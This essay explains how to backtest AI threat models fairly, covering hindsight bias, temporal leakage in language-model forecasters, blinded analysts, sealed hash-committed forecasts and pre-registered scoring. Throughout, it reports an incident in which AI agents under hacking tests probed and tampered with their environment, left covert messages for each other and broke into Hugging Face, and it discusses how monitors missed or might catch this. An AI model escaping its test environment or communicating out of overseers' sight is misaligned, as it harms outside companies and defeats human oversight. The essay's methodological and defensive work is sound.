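STPA has a related method, CAST, for investigating accidents. Investigators have applied it to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Boeing 737 Max. CAST uses the same kind of control map as STPA but explicitly starts from the accident. When people who know about an accident re-run STPA on it, they are more or less doing CAST. This can be a good way to work out what to fix, but it doesn't test whether STPA would have revealed the danger beforehand.

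### Could have found and would have found

A re-run can show that a method could have found the route to an incident, meaning that some series of permitted choices leads there. Saying that the method would have found the route means claiming that people using it at the time would probably have made those choices.

A method can be capable of finding a route and still be unlikely to find it. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts in June 2026 had a 40 per cent chance of including the company's tests, a 30 per cent chance of counting other companies among the possible victims, and a 25 per cent chance of following the relevant scenario far enough. If these were independent, the chance of finding the route was 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 3 per cent. A re-run in which the analysts make all three choices shows only that the chance was above zero.

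Patent law has a formal test for this distinction. An invention must not be obvious, and examiners at the European Patent Office have to judge this after the application has shown them the solution. They start from the closest earlier technology, identify how the invention differs from it, and state the technical problem that the difference solves. Their statement of the problem must not hint at the solution. Then they ask whether a skilled person with that problem would have made the change, not just whether the person could have. There must have been a reason to make it, such as an earlier document that suggested it or an improvement that the person could expect.

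A tester can use these rules. "What could go wrong when we test models for hacking ability with fewer safeguards?" is a fairer starting question than "How might a model under test attack the site that hosts its answers?", which contains the solution. The tester then lists each choice that led to the incident and gives a reason for it that existed before the incident.

What a method would have found may depend on who is assumed to be using it. An OpenAI employee who knew that agents had reached the internet in late May had a good reason to put the internet inside the boundary. Outside researchers did not know this. The same re-run might therefore show that an internal team would have found the route, but only that outsiders could have found it.

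Requiring reasons doesn't remove hindsight, though. So much has been written about AI risk that a determined tester can find an old document to justify almost any choice. Patent examiners face a similar problem, since they already know the invention when they search for earlier documents. It is better to give the task to people who don't know the outcome, because people who know it find it hard to ignore.

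### Hiding the outcome from the analysts

Radiologists have a way to measure hindsight bias. After a woman develops breast cancer, they can check her earlier mammograms for signs that the original reader missed. Readers who know about the cancer tend to find more of these signs than readers who don't know about it and see the same images mixed in with images from healthy women. The difference between the groups shows how much of the apparent negligence is due to hindsight. Including healthy women's images also makes it possible to identify readers who call every image suspicious.

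To test a threat-modelling method such as STPA, a tester could give several teams that don't know about the break-in a description of OpenAI's test set-up as it was in June 2026, along with descriptions of similar set-ups at companies that had no known incident. Each team would apply STPA to every set-up for the same number of hours. The tester would count how many teams identified the route to the break-in, and how many equally alarming scenarios they produced for the other companies. Other teams that knew about the break-in would do the same work, so that the tester could measure how much that knowledge changed the results.

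Few testers could afford enough teams for a precise estimate. Even if all five teams in a test found the route, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that another team would find it would run from about 48 to 100 per cent.

It would also be hard to find AI security specialists who have not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. A less famous incident would work better. For example, a company could use one it has not yet announced and ask analysts from another department to do the work before they learn what happened. The person who writes the description of the system should not know the outcome either. Otherwise, they will tend to include the one server that mattered and leave out dozens that did not.

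### Language models as analysts

A language model trained before July 2026 has no record of the break-in in its training data, so it seems like an ideal analyst. Mylius points out that STPA divides the work into small, well-defined tasks, so models can do more of it than they could in an open-ended analysis. A tester could run the same model 300 times, more fresh attempts than any group of human analysts could make, and count how often it reaches the route. If it does so in nine runs, the estimate is 3 per cent for that model with those instructions.

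The danger is temporal leakage, where information from after the supposed date of the analysis reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when researchers test models' forecasts on past events.

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end, but they mean it as guidance for users. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because the press had already discussed a visit by Xi in October. Developers may also train a model on later user feedback or mention recent events in its standing instructions. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer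 has not changed the model or its instructions since.

An analyst in June 2026 could have searched the web, so it seems fair to let the model do so too, with results limited to earlier dates. But date filters are unreliable. Pages change while keeping their original date, and comments or sidebars may mention recent news. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo won that October. Later events can also change how old pages rank. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology was prominent, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search today for pages from 2025 about testing AI models might put warnings about escapes at the top, although a reader in 2025 would have had to look harder for them. A fixed archive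 with a simple word search avoids these problems but gives worse results.

**The choice of question.** Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will discover alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one set used for backtests, and at least 10 per cent in another, revealed their answers in this way. Questions that researchers write from later news can also reveal their answers. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

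The request for a re-run can reveal the answer too. The prompt "Analyse how OpenAI's hacking tests could affect Hugging Face" names the attacker and the victim. Even a neutral request to analyse OpenAI's tests is a clue if the model infers that it may be in a backtest, since people seldom run backtests on companies where nothing happened. Including companies without incidents in the set of backtests weakens this clue.

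Telling a newer model to forget what it knows is unreliable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Some of the questions were about events that happened before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest were about events after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have been about as accurate on both sets, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap in accuracy.

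The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics, perhaps because the models had read so much about elections. If so, it may also work poorly in re-runs of famous incidents. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Almost 99 per cent of the explanations from models trained specifically to reason did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

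### Measuring the leakage

Leakage does not explain all of the gap in performance between older and newer questions. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on events that happened after the models' training had ended. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, but four still did significantly better on the earlier events than on the later ones. Training data that ends in December is more informative about the following January than about the following autumn. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage "recency".

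The 52 per cent may therefore include some recency. The best evidence that it also includes leakage is a comparison of two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. The comparison uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204, although it was slightly better on questions that neither model had seen. Part of the difference could still come from DeepSeek's better knowledge of the background.

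Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can never separate leakage from the rest. For questions about events before the cutoff,

observed error = honest error − leakage,

and the tester sees only the observed error. If it averages 0.15, the honest error could have been 0.15 with no leakage, or as much as 1 with leakage of 0.85. Asking more questions does not narrow that range. The tester needs some information from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to use it.

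One is to look for a sudden change at a known training cutoff. Honest knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the model's training, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. So

leakage near the cutoff = error just after it − error just before it.

The other is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way:

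leakage = rise in the model's error − rise in the control's error,

where each rise is from the events before the cutoff to those after it. If the model's error rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, leakage accounts for 0.02. A poor control can ruin the estimate. When Zhang and Stadie compared a recent Qwen model with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, they got an apparent leakage of 0.055. With a control they had matched to it in advance, they found no significant leakage.

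They also show why a little leakage can do a lot of damage. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The squared error then falls by

honest error × *w*(2 − *w*).

For example, if a model with no knowledge of the outcome gives a 20 per cent chance to something that then happens, its squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60 per cent, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.16. Leakage reduces the error most for events that most people thought unlikely. These are also the events that people most want to backtest, so a model that retains only a trace of one headline about the break-in could look very good at forecasting.

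To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie leaked information on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. The first copy had no advantage on questions that no document covered. Its advantage on the Brier scale was about 0.01 with one document about a question, about 0.04 with 16, and about 0.06 with 64.

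The change at the cutoff revealed the leakage, but at 0.052 it was more than twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the first copy had also learned to favour "no", which made it worse at later questions. A sudden change is therefore better evidence that leakage exists than of how much it improved each answer.

Among released models, they found one clear case of leakage, in GPT-5.5. They compared it with forecasts from related models that a public archive had stored before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95 per cent interval 0.057 to 0.124), although only 60 of the questions were from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models showed no significant change. The tests also found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but they could reliably detect only effects of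 roughly 0.05 or more. In the experiment with the two copies, 16 documents revealing the answer had a smaller effect than that, so a model can pass the test even if it has read about the outcome many times.

All these estimates need hundreds of dated questions, so they don't help someone studying a single break-in. That person still needs a model trained too early to know about the break-in, such as GPT-5.5. An older model will also lack whatever an analyst could have read in the spring of 2026, so the tester should use a dated archive to supply documents from those months. Even then, the test only shows what GPT-5.5 would have found, and a team of people might have done better or worse.

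### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

A tester can also look for leakage in a model's explanation instead of measuring it in the scores. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single claims and search for the earliest date the public could have known each one. A claim has leaked if that date is later than the supposed date of the forecast.

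Some claims matter more to a forecast than others, so they weight each one by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the forecast's score when the claim joins the others, over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is

total weight of the leaked claims ÷ total weight of all the claims,

ignoring minus signs. Suppose a re-run dated June 2026 relies on three claims: models cheat on tests by looking up answers (weight 0.4), Hugging Face hosts test data (0.2), and agents may keep attacking after they have the answers (0.4). If the public could have known the first two by June but learned the third only from OpenAI's August report, the leakage rate is 40 per cent.

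Zhang, Chen and Stadie tried this on three models and 2,769 questions. On events from before its cutoff, Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 5.2 per cent when given only an instruction about the date. Letting it search the web with a date filter raised the rate to 13.1 per cent. Search raised the other two models' rates as well. With search, the rates were even higher, at 17 to 19 per cent, on events that none of the models could have memorised, so those leaks must have come from the web pages.

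They then built a system that removes leaked claims, searches again for older evidence, and writes a final forecast using only the claims that pass. Compared with filtered search alone, the system cut leakage by 83 to 89 per cent on events before the models' cutoffs, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

This is a large improvement, but the system can check only what a model writes down. In Li and colleagues' experiment, forecasts still seemed to benefit from later knowledge even when their explanations looked clean. The model that writes the final forecast also has the same memory as before. In a threat model, the most important leak may be the selection of facts. Every sentence in a re-run could have been public in 2025, even if the decision to put them together depended on knowledge from July 2026.

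### Splitting the incidents by date

Another safeguard is to build a method using only older incidents and then test it on newer ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) did this in *RiskLens* with a tool that shows AI product designers relevant past incidents. For an email marketing product, for example, it recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. They trained the tool on 9,688 products and 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024. A later collection, running to June 2026, added 755 products and 1,688 incidents.

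For 150 of the later products, GPT-4o compared the tool's top recommendation with the top result of a plain search for similar text. It rated the tool's recommendation better 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original test. The tool kept its advantage even though the market had changed a great deal, with autonomous agents growing from 1 to 18 per cent of the products.

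However, this does not show that the tool could predict incidents. GPT-4o judged which past incident was more relevant to a product, and nobody checked whether the product later caused a similar one. GPT-4o had also provided the relevance ratings used to train the tool, so the tool may have done well partly by matching GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which suggests that its preferences were at least sensible.

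The same data could support a real test of foresight. Tang and colleagues would need to freeze the tool and its list of incidents as of October 2024, use it to list the most likely failures for each product, and then look for products that had failed in those ways by June 2026. They would also need to keep later improvements out of the test. After a study with 21 users, they added 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and retrained the tool. GPT-4o then preferred the retrained tool's choices 91.4 per cent of the time, using criteria that the team had revised with the same users' help. The new version may well be more useful, but its results don't show what a designer would have seen in 2024.

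### Monitors retuned after an incident

OpenAI's search for the origins of the break-in has the same difficulty. OpenAI rechecked earlier training and evaluation runs with a monitor it had improved "using the hindsight of our investigation". It found that agents had tampered with or probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the damage. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common.

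These trends are good evidence of what the models were doing, and a less sensitive monitor would have given a worse picture, but they are poor evidence of what anyone would have noticed in June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, and that only the more significant kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Someone watching during the run would have had to count the serious cases separately to see the rise, and it was much easier to know that in August.

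False alarms matter as well. Suppose that 100 out of a million runs are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff would get about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Investigators looking back after an incident can go directly to the 95 real alerts without sorting through the false ones.

The technical report also describes tests of safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. One is a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. But those runs came from the incident, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would have interrupted harmless work. OpenAI also reports that its product filters would have flagged the models' high-risk answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. Models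 have to attack software in ExploitGym, so the filters would probably have flagged a lot of ordinary test work too, and a flag would not have shown that a model had left the test.

An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began responding to an outage caused by the agents. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the agents had built a message board. The security team removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's new monitors page staff directly, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem. This might have led to a better decision in July, but running the monitors on old logs cannot show how people would have responded.

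For a fairer test, OpenAI could restore a monitor exactly as it was in June, including its instructions and alert thresholds, and run it on a large sample of logs in which most runs had led to no incident. Staff who did not know which runs had led to incidents would then handle the alerts. This would show what the June monitor could have caught if OpenAI had used it on these evaluations, which OpenAI had not done.

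## Proving what was said and when

Anyone who analyses a past incident already knows the outcome, so an honest backtest needs records made before the incident and kept unaltered. Most exercises leave only a summary that the organisers write afterwards, and it can omit a great deal.

### What to keep from an exercise

Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report on malicious uses of AI documents its workshop better than most. An appendix gives the dates, 19 and 20 February 2017, and lists the participants and their employers. On the first day, participants heard presentations on neglected risks, then discussed scenarios and possible defences in small groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical.

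But the report doesn't include the notes or the votes, and it combines ideas from the workshop with its authors' earlier and later research. A reader can't tell which of its 19 scenarios came from the participants, or what they rejected. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were both there. If someone now credited either of them with the hacking scenario, nobody could use the report to disprove it.

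A fuller archive would rule out claims like that one.

| What the archive holds | What a later reader could claim without it |
|---|---|
| The organisers' scenario, word for word | Participants thought of something that the organisers had told them |
| Everything participants produced, including rejected and low-ranked ideas | The idea that came true was the main finding, or nobody thought of it |
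| Probabilities and rankings from the day | Participants considered the event likely |
| The version of the method, with its instructions and time limits | An improved method from a later year produced the old results |
| Participants' roles | Outsiders foresaw something that an insider already knew |
| The date of each item | An idea from after the incident came before it |

Organisers often give participants new information during an exercise, so the archive should record when they did. If they announce at 11:00 that the model has reached the internet, a participant who mentions internet access at 11:05 has not predicted it.

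Rejected ideas also affect the chance match rate. Suppose participants propose 200 ideas and the organisers publish the best 19. If one of the 19 matches a later incident, the tester should calculate the odds of a lucky match among 19. If the match appears only in the notes, the tester should calculate the odds among 200, because all 200 ideas were available to search.

Some participants will speak freely only if nobody can quote them by name. The 2017 workshop used the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An archive can follow this rule by labelling each person with a number and a role, such as "participant 7, runs hacking evaluations". In a small group, the role alone may identify the speaker, which is one reason to keep the archive secret at first.

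### Sealing a file

A company may also want secrecy because a detailed account of how to attack its systems would help attackers. A hash commitment lets the company prove later what the archive said without revealing it now. The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256-bit fingerprints, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 fingerprint, or to find two files that share one.

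The procedure has six steps:

1. The team freezes the archive as a single file and keeps an exact copy. Opening a document and saving it again can change hidden data, and then the fingerprint will no longer match.
2. It generates a salt, which is a string of random data, typically 32 bytes long, and puts it in front of the file.
3. It computes the fingerprint, SHA-256(salt + file), where the plus sign means that one follows the other.
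4. It publishes the fingerprint and stores the file and the salt safely. If it loses either, it can never prove what it sealed.
5. After an incident, or on a date it promised in advance, it reveals the file and the salt.
6. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the published fingerprint, this is the file that the team sealed.

Without the salt, outsiders could guess the file's contents from its fingerprint. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "A model under test will attack Hugging Face." Someone could put the names of 10,000 technology companies into that sentence, compute all the fingerprints in under a second, and see which one matched. With a 32-byte salt, they would have to try about 10^77 salts for each company. Long reports are harder to guess, but many threat models are standard forms with only a few blanks.

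The team should also publish the salt's length with the fingerprint, so that it can't later move the boundary between salt and file. For example, if the file began "It is unlikely that a model will attack an outside company", the team could claim that the first four words belonged to the salt. The fingerprint would still match, but the file would now read as a prediction of the attack.

### Fixing the date

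A fingerprint on the company's own website is weak evidence of a date, because the company could replace it. One alternative is a timestamping authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The team sends the authority the fingerprint but not the file. The authority adds the time, signs the two together with a secret key, and returns the result. Anyone can check the signature using the authority's public key. However, a dishonest authority, or someone who stole its key, could sign a false date. Using two unrelated authorities reduces this risk.

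OpenTimestamps, a free service, does not rely on any single organisation's honesty. It combines fingerprints from many users into one and records the result in a Bitcoin transaction. Thousands of computers store Bitcoin's public ledger. Each block in the ledger contains the previous block's fingerprint, so changing an old entry would require redoing the enormous computation behind that block and every later one. A proof usually takes a few hours to complete. The time on a block can be wrong by an hour or two, but that is accurate enough for most threat models.

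Either kind of timestamp shows only that the file existed by a certain time. A file counts as foresight only if it predates the event, not just the news of it. A file sealed on 14 July 2026, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face but before the company disclosed it, could have come from someone who had already seen the logs. Even a file from June might reflect inside knowledge if its author worked at OpenAI and had heard about the warning signs in May. The archive's record of participants' roles helps readers judge what an author might have known.

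It doesn't prove authorship either. Someone could copy a colleague's forecast, put their own name on it and seal it.

### One fingerprint for many scenarios

A company that wants to reveal one scenario and keep the rest secret can use a Merkle tree. If it has eight scenarios, it gives each its own salt and computes eight fingerprints. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new one for each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, then one, and publishes only the last.

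To reveal scenario 3, the company publishes that scenario's text and salt, along with the fingerprints of scenario 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. A reader computes scenario 3's fingerprint and combines it with scenario 4's, then combines the result with the pair's fingerprint, and then with the group's. If the final result matches the fingerprint the company originally published, scenario 3 was in the original set. In a balanced tree of *n* scenarios, revealing one requires log₂ *n* extra fingerprints, rounded up, so revealing one of 1,000 scenarios would require ten.

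Each scenario needs a separate salt because the proof for one exposes the fingerprint of its neighbour. Without a salt on scenario 4, a reader could try to work out its contents by checking guesses against the exposed fingerprint.

After the break-in, a company with such a tree could have revealed a scenario about test machines reaching the internet while keeping secret one about thieves stealing its models. But if it sealed every paragraph separately, it could reveal a warning and hide the next paragraph, which called the danger remote. Each sealed item should therefore include the scenario's text, probability and ranking.

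### Revealing only the hits

Sealed forecasts are easy to abuse. Suppose a forecaster is asked four yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether a model under test will break into an outside company and whether its developer will admit it within a week. There are 16 possible combinations of answers, so the forecaster can seal 16 files, one for each combination, and reveal only the correct one at the end of the year. That file will have a real timestamp and four right answers, even if the forecaster had no idea what would happen.

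Sealing only some of the combinations still inflates the credit. If all 16 are equally likely, someone without foresight who seals *k* of them has a *k*/16 chance of including the correct one. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 16/*k*.

| Combinations sealed | Chance that one is right by luck | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 |
| 8 | 50% | 2 |
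| 16 | 100% | 1 |

Adding detail to a prediction does not solve the problem, because someone could still seal every possible answer and reveal only the correct one. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 combinations of answers, but an ordinary laptop could seal them all in seconds, and a Merkle tree could cover them with one fingerprint. A reader who saw 20 correct answers and a valid proof might be very impressed. The only clue would be the proof's length, because it would contain 20 extra fingerprints, enough for a tree of about a million items.

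Authors should publish the number of sealed forecasts at the start and reveal all of them by a fixed date, so that they can't disclose only the successful ones. Publishing a separate fingerprint for each forecast makes the number easy to check, whereas a single combined fingerprint hides it. Any forecast that an author fails to reveal should count as a miss, whatever the reason, because an author could hide a bad forecast by claiming to have lost the salt needed to verify it.

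If the material is too dangerous to publish, a trusted outsider can open all the items, score them under rules fixed in advance, and publish only the totals. The outsider should first check the fingerprints to make sure the company has handed over everything it sealed.

But an author could seal other forecasts elsewhere, perhaps under another name, and a count on a public page would miss them. Readers should therefore give full credit only to forecasts that their authors announced at the time, in a place they had named beforehand. If an author first reveals a fingerprint along with the correct forecast it belongs to, nobody can know how many other fingerprints the author made. Organisations that run exercises regularly could keep a public register and add an entry before each exercise starts, so that readers can notice a missing result.

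### Documents that change after publication

Few people have sealed their threat models, so a backtest usually relies on public documents, which their authors can revise. For example, a second version of the 2018 report appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2024, almost seven years after the first. The authors could have adjusted the scenarios to fit what had happened in between.

The University of Cambridge's repository stored a copy of the first version in April 2024, so the two versions can be compared. The hacking scenarios, the ransomware story, the overall assessment and the conclusion are word for word the same in both. The second version even lists Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, published in 2018, as forthcoming. Only the date on these passages is new, so Brundage and colleagues can have credit for them as of 2018. Anyone quoting a different passage should compare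 it in both versions first.

Using the wrong date would change the verdict, even though the words are the same. The report's five-year window closed well before the break-in at Hugging Face if it started in 2018, but it runs until December 2029 and includes the break-in if it started with the second version.

The Top 10 list of security risks for applications built on language models also has misleading dates. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released the "2025" edition on 17 November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). It released the "2026" edition on 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. OWASP (2026) says this edition draws on thousands of real incidents. Someone who saw only the year on the cover might think the "2026" edition came out before July.

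The difference matters because the new edition changed the ranking. It kept all ten categories but reordered eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more freedom or access than it should have, rose to third. The editors may well have decided on this before the break-in, since applications had been giving models more tools for some time. But without a dated draft, the higher ranking shouldn't count as foresight. The editors also renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover any hidden material an attacker can read back. A wider category will match more incidents, so a tester should use the old definition for events before the change.

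OWASP keeps earlier editions on its website, but their dates need checking. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), which covers an update that addressed 35 suggestions and tightened the risk definitions, is dated 18 October 2023. The download page for the same version, OWASP's *LLM Top 10 for LLMs 2024* (2024), is dated 11 April 2024. A tester who relied on the April date would wrongly deny the list credit for anything it described that happened that winter.

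MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 101 in the May 2026 release (MITRE, 2026). A larger catalogue is more likely to match an incident by chance, so a tester needs to know which version existed at the time and how many techniques it listed.

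Version 5.0.0 also introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. An incident can change a technique's label. If MITRE moved a technique from "feasible" to "realized" because of the break-in, a reader who saw only the current label might think that real attacks of this kind were already on record in June.

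Anyone can look up the old labels, because MITRE keeps the ATLAS data in a public GitHub repository with a changelog. The owner of a repository can rewrite its history, but comparing it with other people's copies would reveal the change. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 26 such copies in March 2026, though each includes only the history up to its last update.

It is worth checking these dates before crediting ATLAS with anticipating the break-in. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* reports that the catalogue gained a technique called "Escape to Host", in which an agent uses its tools to get out of its isolated environment, in February 2026, five months before the break-in. But the page also states that its version numbers come mainly from a commercial vendor, not from MITRE's own changelog. Official files can be wrong as well. A copy of one early update, MITRE's *July 2022* (2022),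 has "2021-07" in its file name, but its heading is dated a year later, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking techniques, has better records. MITRE's *Version History* links to old versions of the whole website and gives the dates when each was current. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that version 19 replaced version 18.1 on 28 April 2026 and that the next major release came in October. Version 19 was therefore current during the July break-in and is the right version to score against it. The October release came with one changelog for people and another for software. In a changelog of this kind, MITRE prints the old and new wording of an entry side by side, so a tester can see whether a helpful phrase was there before the incident.

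AI companies could treat their own threat models the same way. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It has a space for scenarios in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A company that adopts the template promises to publish any update when it takes effect, keep a changelog, and link to previous versions. A committee must approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company would still control these records, so it would help to timestamp each version and have an outside archive keep a copy.

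Closing a record to further changes is safer still. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a question from a forecasting site that has shut down and is now a permanent read-only archive. The question was whether a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026, 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4 per cent, and no such attack happened.

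The archive keeps the question's full conditions along with the 4 per cent forecast. An attack had to involve substantial use of AI, be credibly attributed to a state, and cause measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. Attacks attributed only to non-state actors didn't count. With these conditions on record, no one can cite the forecast as proof that forecasters had dismissed the danger of something like the Hugging Face break-in, which was outside the question's scope.

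The archive also charts the crowd's forecast day by day. The 4 per cent figure dates from the end of the period, when there was hardly any time left for an attack, so a forecast from December would be a better test of foresight. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative doesn't show individual forecasts, and the comments are no longer available, so anyone who took part and now remembers giving a much higher figure has only their memory to rely on.

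## Fixing the scoring rules in advance

A sealed, dated file proves what people wrote before an incident, but somebody still has to decide whether the incident matches it. Suppose participants in a 2025 workshop sealed the sentence "AI coding agents could do serious damage to the companies that use them." Two years later, an agent deletes a week of orders at a small online shop. The organisers call that serious damage and claim a success. A critic replies that shops lose data all the time. The timestamp doesn't help resolve this, because both sides agree on the sentence and its date.

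Pre-registration means putting predictions and their scoring rules on record, with a date, before anyone knows the outcomes. The rules must be dated as early as the scenarios, so it is simplest to seal both in the same file.

### A registration form

Organisers can write the rules at the end of an exercise, once participants have proposed their scenarios. The last column of this table shows the vague sentence about coding agents rewritten as an entry that a group might have submitted in December 2026.

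| Part of the form | What the organisers write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | The scenario exactly as participants put it | "AI coding agents could do serious damage to the companies that use them" |
| Claim | One event, with thresholds that an outsider can check | An AI agent doing software work for a company deletes or corrupts live customer data without a person telling it to, and at least 1,000 customers cannot reach their data for two hours or more |
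| Deadline | The first and last dates that count | The data loss begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | The group's figure, with each participant's own figure in the archive | 30 per cent |
| Source of incidents | One list, and the day on which scorers will copy it | Every 2027 incident in the AI Incident Database, as it stands on 31 March 2028 |
| Matching rule | The conditions for a match, with examples of a hit, a partial hit and a miss | Every condition in the claim must hold (examples below) |
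| Scorers | Who they are and what they may see | Three people who did not take part and have not seen the probabilities |
| Decoys | How many, on what subject, and who writes them | 20 invented incidents involving AI agents and company software, by a writer who has not read the claim |
| Disputes | Who decides, and what happens to a claim that nobody can settle | Two of the three scorers decide; if they cannot, a named outsider does; the organisers publish the number of claims left unsettled |

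The probability depends on the source of incidents, because companies don't report every accident. The group is forecasting whether the database will list such an event. If participants think there is a 50 per cent chance that the event will happen, and a 60 per cent chance that the database will list it if it does, they should register 30 per cent.

For the matching rule, a clear hit would be an agent that tidies a payroll company's database and deletes the records of 4,000 customers, who can't log in for a day. If the agent deleted only 200 customers' records, that would be a partial hit. The example of a miss should be a close one, because people argue about close cases. It could be a hacker who takes over the agent and orders it to delete the 4,000 records. This is a miss because a person gave the order, though a sympathetic reader might well accept it as a hit afterwards because the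 damage is the same.

Partial hits are hard to score because the usual scoring rules for probabilities require a yes-or-no outcome. The organisers can avoid having to decide how much credit a partial hit deserves by registering a second, looser claim. This claim leaves out the 1,000 customers and the two hours, and has its own probability, such as 45 per cent. If 200 customers lose their records, the strict claim fails and the loose one comes true.

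By 2028 the scorers will know about the 2027 incidents from the news, but the organisers can still withhold the group's probabilities and not reveal which descriptions are decoys. If the scorers match several decoys to the claim, the rule was too loose.

Even careful wording will not prevent every dispute. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024), a guide for researchers, recommends judging a departure from the plan by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose a false claim. If the database closes in mid-2027, the scorers will have to use another list, and this does little harm if they choose it before looking at its contents. But if an incident affects 850 customers and someone proposes lowering the threshold to 800, the scorers should refuse, because the change would make it easier for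 the claim to pass.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If the group gave its claim a 5 per cent probability and the event happened, the score would be (1 − 0.05)², or 0.90. At 40 per cent, it would be (1 − 0.40)², or 0.36.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too, but the score has no upper limit.

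| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.00 | 6.91 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

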